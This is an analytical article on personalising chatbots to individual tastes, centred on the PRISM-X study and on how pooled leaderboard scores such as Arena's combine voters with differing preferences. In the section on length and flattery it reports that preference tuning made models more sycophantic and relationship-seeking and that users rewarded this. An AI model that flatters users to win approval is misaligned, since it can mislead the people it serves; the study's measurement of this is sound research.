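Li and colleagues designed the method to capture tastes that people don't put into words, and found that it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. But *PRISM-X* notes that tests of such methods usually rely on simulated users.

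### A clear gain from tuning and a small one from individual tuning

The table shows the main results. The second row estimates the share of first places from the full rankings.

| Measure | Individual | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Ranked first after the conversation | 31% | 30% | 22% | 17% |
| Rating compared with generic | +5.8 | +4.3 | – | −3.6 |
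| Weekly bid compared with generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but pooled tuning alone produced three quarters of the gain in ratings. Individual tuning added another 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3. It also added 10 cents to the subscription bids, which averaged $2.96, though the researchers never sold any subscriptions.

The opening choices imply that the individual model would beat the generic one in 59% of side-by-side comparisons, but the pooled one in only 53%. These win rates are equivalent to leads of about 64 and 19 points on Arena's scale. The lead over the pooled model is just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). In the rankings after the full conversations, the individual model's win rate against the pooled one falls to 51%, with a range of 49% to 53%.

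Broadly the same order held in all four topics, as these ratings relative to the generic model show.

| Topic | Individual | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | +3.7 | +4.0 | −4.3 |
| Emotional wellbeing | +5.3 | +3.7 | −2.2 |
| Values | +6.7 | +4.9 | −4.9 |
| Controversy | +7.5 | +4.7 | −3.1 |

The tuned models did better than the generic one, and the prompted model came last every time. The individual model led the pooled one in three topics, but the two tied in unguided conversations. Its lead was largest on controversial subjects, where we might expect people's tastes to differ most. But each lead has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so that pattern could easily be chance.

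### The prompted model's poor result

*PRISM-X* concludes that putting information about users into the prompt made the answers less appealing. This conclusion is too strong, because half of the participants saw a prompted model that also differed in size from the generic one. The paper calls the differences between the four prompted versions minimal, but in its appendix the 70-billion-parameter version scores 6.0 points below the 8-billion-parameter one, which is more than the gain from individual tuning.

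The 8-billion-parameter model prompted with a description of the user scored about 58, and the generic model, which is the same model without the description, scored about 59. The description therefore made little difference, much as answers with stored memories split opinion about evenly under ordinary instructions. It also mattered little whether the prompt contained only demographic facts or a full profile. It is unclear why people disliked the larger model. It may have kept more strictly to the requested length of about 50 words, but the paper doesn't report length by model size.

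The researchers caution that a leading commercial chatbot might make better use of the same profile, because they used small open models and did not optimise the prompts.

### Is the extra gain personal?

Technical failures make the 1.5-point difference between the individual and pooled models harder to interpret. About 7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model failed most often. The main analysis adjusts for these errors statistically. Removing every session with an error instead reduced the individual model's lead in ratings to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Its lead in opening choices barely changed, so those choices are better evidence that people slightly prefer the individual model.

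Even a reliable lead wouldn't show that the model had learned individual tastes. The two models were trained differently, and the individual one might write answers that everyone likes slightly better. The comparison lacks a control in which the model runs with another participant's code. If people liked those answers as much as the ones written with their own code, the gain wouldn't come from matching their individual tastes. Hong and colleagues used this kind of control when they scrambled user profiles.

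People apparently call an answer personalised largely because they like it, so their sense of personalisation can't show whether they prefer a model tuned to their own ratings. Participants also picked the opening answer that felt most personalised, and in 79.4% of trials it was the one they liked best. The pooled model had no information about the participant, yet its odds of being picked as most personalised were 1.5 times the generic model's. The odds for the prompted model, whose instructions described the participant, were a fifth lower than the generic model's.

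### Length, flattery and friendliness

Opening answers from the tuned models averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being the favourite. PRISM's raters had given longer answers higher scores in 2023, so the tuned models probably learned from those scores to write longer answers.

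The next table shows each tuned model's advantage over the generic one before and after adjustment for length.

| Measure | Individual | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite opening answer | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 |
| Odds of ranking first | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 |
| Rating | +5.8 → +3.3 | +4.3 → +2.5 |

*PRISM-X* takes the individual model's remaining advantage as a sign that personalisation helps in ways that length doesn't explain. But the relevant comparison is with the pooled model. Against it, the individual model keeps its small lead in opening choices, where both models wrote answers of similar length, but loses it in the rankings. Adjusting the later measures for length may also overcorrect, since people tend to have longer conversations with a model they like.

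The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. Specificity means giving concrete detail suited to the user's situation.

Responses that were more specific, sycophantic or relationship-seeking got higher ratings, even with length held constant. Each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much tuning changed each trait gives about 2.2 points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. The extra length would add another 1.9. If these associations are causal, they account for about 6 of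 the 7 points that separate the two tuned models from the other two, on average.

The causal direction is less certain over a whole conversation. When the model was more sycophantic, the user tended to be more sycophantic in the next message, and vice versa, so a pleased user may have prompted some of the flattery. The opening answers avoid this problem because the models wrote them before the user could react. In those answers, each additional point of sycophancy was still associated with 10% higher odds of being the favourite, while the link with relationship-seeking could not be distinguished from chance.

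People made these judgements after a few minutes of conversation. A person may enjoy agreement in a short trial but find it unhelpful over months of use, which the experiment could not measure.

### How well different measures of preference agree

Within a session, about 65% of the measures on average identified the same favourite model. Ratings and bids agreed most often, in 72.3% of cases. Stated preferences matched behaviour much less often, in 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models. Behaviour was measured by which model a participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers and by how much they wrote to each one.

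People's stated favourites may still have been sincere. They were told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, so writing to a model didn't mean they had freely chosen to use it. Someone might also write more to a model because it misunderstood them. A fairer behavioural test would let people stop using the models they disliked and record which one they returned to the next day.

Participants rated the models just after ranking them, but their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 68.8% of cases. Some mismatches may not mean that people changed their minds, since a person who rates two models equally still has to rank one above the other. The two tuned models were also so similar that people could easily have swapped their order.

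This inconsistency probably hides only a small benefit from individual tuning. The ratings and rankings put 79% of pairs in the same order. If they are independent readings of one underlying preference, people follow that preference about 88% of the time. Correcting for the errors would then raise the individual model's win rate over the pooled one only from 53% to about 54%.

A few people could still benefit a lot from an individual model even if the average benefit is small. If 90% of participants had no preference between the two models and the other 10% preferred the individual one 77% of the time, its overall win rate would also be 53%. A natural check is whether people whose 2023 ratings were unusual gained more than those with typical tastes, but the paper doesn't report this.

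### Two years later

The codes came from ratings that were almost two years old. If tastes had changed since then, the individual model would have been adapting to outdated preferences. In that time, the share of participants who used chatbots every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%.

Their stated preferences changed much less. The researchers showed each participant their own 2023 statement about how a chatbot should behave, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. When invited to revise it, 46.8% did, mostly with short edits. The researchers also sorted the contents of the statements into 20 themes. Only participants' requests for guidance suited to them personally became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

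The 92% probably overstates the stability somewhat, since people may be inclined to endorse their own words when they see them again. It also concerns general wishes, whereas the codes depended on ratings of particular answers. In a reanalysis of the original PRISM data, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people's relative priorities in the survey did not predict how much weight they gave to an answer's length when rating it. But people whose written comments after a conversation asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, even in other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers rewarded it more.

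Researchers could test directly whether people's tastes had lasted by asking them to rate the same answers they rated in 2023 again.

### Why the individual gain was small

People may largely share the same tastes. If nearly everyone prefers specific, fairly long and agreeable answers, a pooled model can learn this from everybody, and individual codes add little. The large gain from pooled tuning fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues also found that the most useful personal information improved predictions of people's choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

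But the same reanalysis found that people differ consistently in how much they reward certain features, especially length. These differences were hard to estimate because the median person had only six conversations. A small gain from personal information could therefore reflect too little data per person, even if tastes differ substantially.

Other papers that prepared PRISM for training personalised models report similarly little data per person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) had a median of 22 pairs of answers per person after filtering, and *Drift* (2025) had an average of 19.5 examples. Suppose someone picks the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and most people do so 50% of the time. With 20 pairs, the margin of error on that person's rate is about 22 points, which is too wide to distinguish them from most people. With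 3,750 pairs, the margin falls below 2 points.

The method or the model may also have been too weak. Ten numbers per person may not be enough to describe someone's taste, and a model with 8 billion parameters may not be able to act on a subtle preference even after learning it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) partly supports this explanation. It tested reward models on pairs of good answers that differed mainly in how well they suited a particular person, and the best model chose correctly 75.94% of the time. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated only weakly with people's ratings (about 0.3). However, trained annotators in that study agreed only moderately with one another, so inconsistent ratings may explain part of the low correlation.

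Studies of other methods don't yet show that a better one would solve the problem. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) used a few comparisons from each person to select an output for them from a prepared set. The improvements found with simulated users carried over to people choosing by their own tastes. But the study compared the selected outputs with the model's default output, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing outputs that most people would like. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* used PRISM to test a method that steers a model's internal activity without retraining it. Adapting the method to each user produced the most accurate predictions, but the sample was only 197 and the advantage was within sampling error.

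*PRISM-X* also raises the possibility that the pooled model was already adapting to people through their prompts. Someone who asks how to pray about a decision probably wants a different kind of answer from someone who asks for the evidence on prayer, and a pooled model can learn that without any information about who is asking. If so, individual codes should have helped more with emotional wellbeing, which was not one of PRISM's conversation types. The individual model's lead on that topic was 1.6 points, close to its average, though the margin of error does not rule out a larger effect.

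Researchers could separate these explanations by collecting far more ratings from each person and training individual models on 20, 200 and 2,000 pairs. If the individual models' lead over pooled tuning grew steadily with more pairs, a shortage of data would be the main cause. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a dataset with enough ratings per person for a first attempt. In it, 40 people each made about 3,750 choices between summaries of Reddit posts, although their preferences in summaries may not carry over to conversation.

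If the personalised model's lead stayed small, the cause could be shared tastes or a weak method. Repeating the training with a larger model and more detailed codes would test the method. Shared tastes could be tested without a personalised model, by having several people judge the same pairs of answers twice, some weeks apart. If people agreed with each other almost as often as they agreed with their own earlier choices, there would be little individual taste for any method to learn.

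## What a single score averages over

In *PRISM-X*, one model tuned on everyone's ratings pleased people almost as much as models tuned to each person. A leaderboard also pools everyone's choices into one score per chatbot. If voters broadly agree, a higher score means a better-liked chatbot. If they want different things, the meaning of the score depends on how the Bradley–Terry formula combines their votes.

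### How a second choice can come first

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the formula ranks options by their Borda count, meaning here their average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited votes and equally many comparisons of every pair. The result holds whatever makes the votes differ, including who voted, what they needed and what question they answered.

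Fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Options with higher scores always have more predicted wins, so the option that won most often must have the highest score.

Suppose 60% of users rank three chatbots A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Chatbot A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 0.6. B loses to A but wins every comparison with C, so its average is 0.7, and C's is 0.2. B therefore gets the highest score, even though most users prefer A to B. The table compares the votes with the win rates that the fitted scores predict.

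| Comparison | Actual result | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A vs B | A wins 60% | A wins 42% |
| A vs C | A wins 60% | A wins 78% |
| B vs C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |

If C leaves the leaderboard, A leads B by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind. On a board with hundreds of chatbots, one departure would barely change the averages, so the order would reverse only if many chatbots like C left or the two leaders were nearly tied.

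An organisation that wants to avoid annoying people might sensibly pick B, because B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of users. But an organisation deciding only between A and B would please more people with A, even though B has the higher score.

The order can also depend on how often the site shows each pair. If it paired A with B ten times as often as it paired either with C, the same preferences would put A first. Chen and colleagues describe how Arena chooses the pairs and changes how often it shows each model as models are added and removed. Its published method corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that appear less often.

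### Votes don't record how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from an answer that mentions the grants, and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants adds 3.2 points of benefit per user on average, but 80% of users would prefer an answer that leaves them out.

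If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the votes would be the same but the average benefit would be −0.4. No method can tell these two cases apart from votes alone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They also show that the ranking by votes matches the ranking by average benefit if people's differences add the same kind of random variation to the value of every option. That condition might roughly hold for two general-purpose chatbots, but it clearly fails when an answer matters enormously to a few people.

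Their experiment with a real training dataset shows how mixing task framings affects a reward model. Some raters in the dataset had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, but the combined data didn't show which question each rater had answered. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%.

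The researchers then trained a model to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. Judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced the rate to 13.4%, and the model was only 2 points less accurate than the combined model at predicting which ordinary answers people found more helpful. Answers that scored well on one question and badly on the other had wide ranges, so the model could detect the conflict without labels, though it could not identify what the conflict was about.

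### When the mix of prompts changes

A pooled score also averages over tasks, so it can change with the mix of prompts even if the chatbot and people's tastes stay the same. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of comparisons with a rival on coding prompts and 40% on requests for advice. It wins 54% overall if 70% of the prompts are about coding, but 46% if only 30% are. On Arena's scale, that moves it from 28 points ahead of its rival to 28 points behind, a swing more than twice the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

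Arena's mix of prompts changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that languages other than English made up 23.9% of its prompts in April 2023 and 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. New products can also change the mix. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that the image generator nano-banana had brought in a wave of image requests, some of them sent to models that couldn't generate images. The site removed the votes on those requests from its rankings.

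A changing mix of prompts causes the most trouble when some models are no longer being tested. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two tasks, gradually shifting the prompts from one task to the other. Retiring one model halfway through produced a different final ranking from keeping all four. They also found that Arena had cut the sampling of 205 of its 243 public models to almost nothing without announcing it. The simulation used invented win rates, some of which reversed sharply between tasks, so it shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it distorted Arena's.

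### Reweighting to a stated population

Someone who knows their own mix of tasks can correct for part of this. They take the win rate in each category and weight it by that category's share of their own use:

Win rate = Σ (share of category × win rate in category)

If a company's staff use a chatbot for coding 20% of the time and for advice 80%, the company would expect the chatbot above to win 44% of comparisons, whatever the leaderboard's mix of tasks. Scores can be weighted by groups of people in the same way. HUMAINE, for example, weights its raters to match the census.

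Reweighting can't add information about a group that rarely votes. If a group makes up half of the target population but cast only 5% of the votes, half of the result depends on that 5%. Reweighting also assumes that the people in a category resemble the ones the user cares about. Professional programmers and students both ask coding questions but may prefer different answers.

A pooled score can't be corrected for a context that nobody recorded. Suppose the cheerful answer about coffee wins 60% of votes, and 20% of the voters have high blood pressure. The answer might win 70% of votes from healthy people and 20% from the others, or it might win 65% and 40%. Both pairs give 60% overall. In a clinic where half the patients have high blood pressure, the cheerful answer would win 45% of the time in the first case and 52.5% in the second. The clinic can't tell from the pooled votes which answer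 its patients would prefer, even if it knows how many of them have the condition.

### What pooled votes do well

Arena's voters mostly judge answers to their own questions, so their circumstances affect the score even though they aren't recorded. If the voters and their tasks resemble a developer's intended users and their tasks, the pooled score already reflects those circumstances in about the right proportions.

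A large overall lead also usually holds within individual groups. Suppose win rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A chatbot that wins 52% of votes overall would then lose to its rival in about a third of groups, while one that wins 70% would lose in almost none. This fits HUMAINE's results, where the top of the ranking was stable across groups but chatbots with similar scores changed places.

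The order also holds in some cases where the formula clearly fails. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. This may be because people find it easier to compare two models that differ in only a few details, but differences between voters could produce the same pattern, and the votes can't distinguish between the two explanations.

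Correcting for this made the predicted odds between related models more accurate but barely changed the leaderboard's order. A reader who wants a rough order can therefore use the ordinary scores with little loss, but a company checking whether its new version beats the old one should look at direct comparisons between the two. The correction concerns how decisive votes are, so it can't show that the order would hold for a different set of voters.

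An average is also the right measure for some decisions. A school that can license only one chatbot has to trade some pupils' preferences against others', even if it has a ranking for each pupil. It needs an average over its own pupils and their work.

### Unknown voters and opposing groups

Arena's score averages the preferences of people who visit the site and vote. Arena reported in 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes across all its boards. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, and people who vote may differ from those who don't. Singh and colleagues say the site's users lean towards developers. They cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A larger sample of the same visitors would reduce the margin of error but would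 not make the sample more representative of the general public.

Two very different populations can also produce the same scores. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in exactly the reverse order. In another, people are split evenly among ten different rankings. The vote between any two models splits the same way in both populations, so the formula ranks the models from a to f each time.

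Suppose people try the top three models and keep their favourite. In the varied population, those three include everyone's first choice, but in the divided one, they are the three models that 40% of people like least. Moving f into the top three would fix this, but an analyst can't tell from the pooled votes that it is needed. They would have to know how each person voted on several pairs.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking method with a fairer standard. For any k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same model outside the top k to every model in it. With a top five, for example, no more than 20% of users should prefer the same missing model to all five. In simulations based on Arena data, the ordinary ranking failed this test for the top four or five models when users had sharply clustered tastes, while their method passed every time. When tastes within each cluster varied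 widely, the ordinary ranking passed too.

The users were simulated, though, and the researchers gave each cluster the ranking from one of Arena's 20 largest prompt categories, as if each person had only one kind of task. Someone who asks for both code and poems would belong to two clusters. The method also needs several votes from each user on pairs chosen for that user, which Arena's existing logs don't contain.

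In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They found that 72% cancelled out, because another voter had made the opposite choice between the same models. They conclude that the overall ranking combines groups with conflicting preferences, divided mainly by language.

When 72% of votes cancel, the preferred model in a pair has still typically won about 64% of decisive votes. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, for example, 36 votes on each side cancel, which is 72% of the total. Votes would also cancel if every group had the same tastes, because prompts differ and voters are inconsistent.

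Moondra and colleagues also report that five rankings together "cover" 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote is covered if at least one of the rankings gave the winner a high enough probability. A varied set of rankings can pass this test easily. For example, a ranking and its reverse would together favour the winner of every vote, even if people had voted by tossing a coin.

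The evidence on language has a similar weakness. The researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes and tested them on those same votes. Fifty votes can't reliably rank 52 models, but a flexible formula can fit so few votes closely and produce very large gaps between scores. Random groups of votes produced smaller gaps, but this is some evidence that language matters only if those groups were equally small. Testing each ranking on new votes in the same language would settle the question. Even then, a separate ranking for Turkish might show that some models write poor Turkish, rather than that Turkish speakers have different tastes, though it would be useful to them either way.

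### Categories, style and rankings for one prompt

Arena has responded to the problem of mixed tasks by dividing its votes into categories. The text leaderboard opens on "Overall", but readers can filter it, including by prompts from experts and prompts associated with particular occupations, two sets of rankings that Arena announced in November 2025. The categories separate different kinds of task, but people who ask the same kind of question may still have different needs.

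The site also adjusts for style. LMSYS (2024) introduced a version of the ranking that controls for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. It does this by adding the differences in these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here γ is each feature's estimated effect on the vote. Suppose A wins 55% of votes, and its heavier formatting alone would win 53% against an equally good rival. Removing that advantage leaves A with a win rate of about 52%. When LMSYS applied the adjustment to difficult prompts in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first and Llama 3.1 405B to third. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the approach to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

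The adjusted score estimates how models would compare if they wrote in the same style, which is useful for a developer who plans to set the format anyway. It is not necessarily a fairer measure of quality, because the adjustment removes advantages that may reflect real usefulness. A list of steps may help someone change a tyre, and an answer may be longer because it is more complete. The adjustment also assumes that style affects all voters equally, although on the French site bold text affected votes much less after several questions than after one.

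Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Arena, take the division by task much further in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They point out that only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases, so Arena would need around a million votes in total to produce a separate SQL ranking. Instead, they trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to read a prompt and predict a score for each of 130 chatbots. Averaging the predicted win rates over a company's own prompts gives a ranking for that company. With 100 to 250 prompts, this method came close to Arena's own rankings for Chinese and for mathematics.

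On votes held back for testing, knowing the prompt improved predictions several times as much as the ordinary leaderboard improved on blind guessing, though some of this gain may have come from predicting ties. The researchers also built a router, which sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, its best version scored 1389 on Arena, compared with 1364 for the best single chatbot.

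That 25-point lead equals a win rate of about 54%, a modest gain from choosing a chatbot separately for each prompt. The lead may also be slightly inflated, because it comes from the best of four routers, and the researchers attribute that router's unexpected lead over larger versions to chance. All four routers beat the best single chatbot. In each contestant's weakest category, the gap was 51 points, or a win rate of 57%, so the router's main benefit was avoiding bad matches between chatbot and task. The method uses no information about the person beyond what the prompt reveals, so two people who type the same question get the same ranking.

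In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank chatbots without new votes by using reward models trained on millions of users' preferences. This makes testing faster, but an ordinary reward model pools voters as the leaderboard does, so it would judge new chatbots by the same averaged preferences.

### Private tests and public scores

A pooled score can also mislead if companies choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. When a company tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score reflects luck as well as quality. The lead researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

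The paper's simulations give two different estimates of the benefit of testing several versions of a model, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and a gain of about 50 from 20. Arena replied that such estimates depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of under 52%, which is little evidence of a difference in quality but could still move a model several places near the top of the leaderboard.

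Cohere also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Arena correctly pointed out that their margins of error overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company can exploit that noise if it can publish only the better score. Two versions that did differ scored 1059 and 1097, and their margins also overlapped slightly.

The deeper disagreement is about real differences between versions. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find the version people like best. This is reasonable if Arena's voters resemble the company's customers. If they don't, the company may choose a version that suits Arena's mix of puzzles and coding questions over one that suits its customers better. New votes from the same public would confirm the choice, because the version really is better for them.

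Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They also trained a small model with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show how much the training would raise a score from human votes. But the contrast between the two tests suggests that a model can improve on Arena's kind of prompt without improving in general.

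Arena agreed to mark retired models and to state publicly that any company may test several versions. It also agreed to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. It did not accept the recommendation to publish the scores of every private version, which would let readers see how many versions a company had tried.

### Learning from individuals instead

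Gârbacea argues that developers should stop training chatbots on pooled preferences. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a pooled reward model favours directness, and the 40% get a chatbot that doesn't suit them. Someone in that 40% may also be in the minority on formality and level of detail. With three independent 60–40 splits, a chatbot built from majority tastes would fully suit only 22% of people.

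That argument shows that most people differ from the average somewhere, but not that they mind much. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark that scores outputs automatically instead of asking users which they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, where real people chose the responses they preferred, individual tuning added little to pooled tuning. For now, the case for personal models therefore rests more on the argument about averages than on measured user satisfaction.

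Gârbacea also accepts that personalised chatbots could trap people in their existing views or manipulate them, and proposes keeping the same safety rules for everyone while personalising the rest. It will be hard to decide what belongs under the safety rules. Agreeing with a user's opinions looks like a matter of taste, and people in *PRISM-X* rewarded it, but it could also mislead them.

A personal score also averages over different situations. A model trained on all the choices of the person who loves mouth-numbing food, with no data on who else was at the table, would learn a preference for something in between, or for whichever kind of dinner came up more often.
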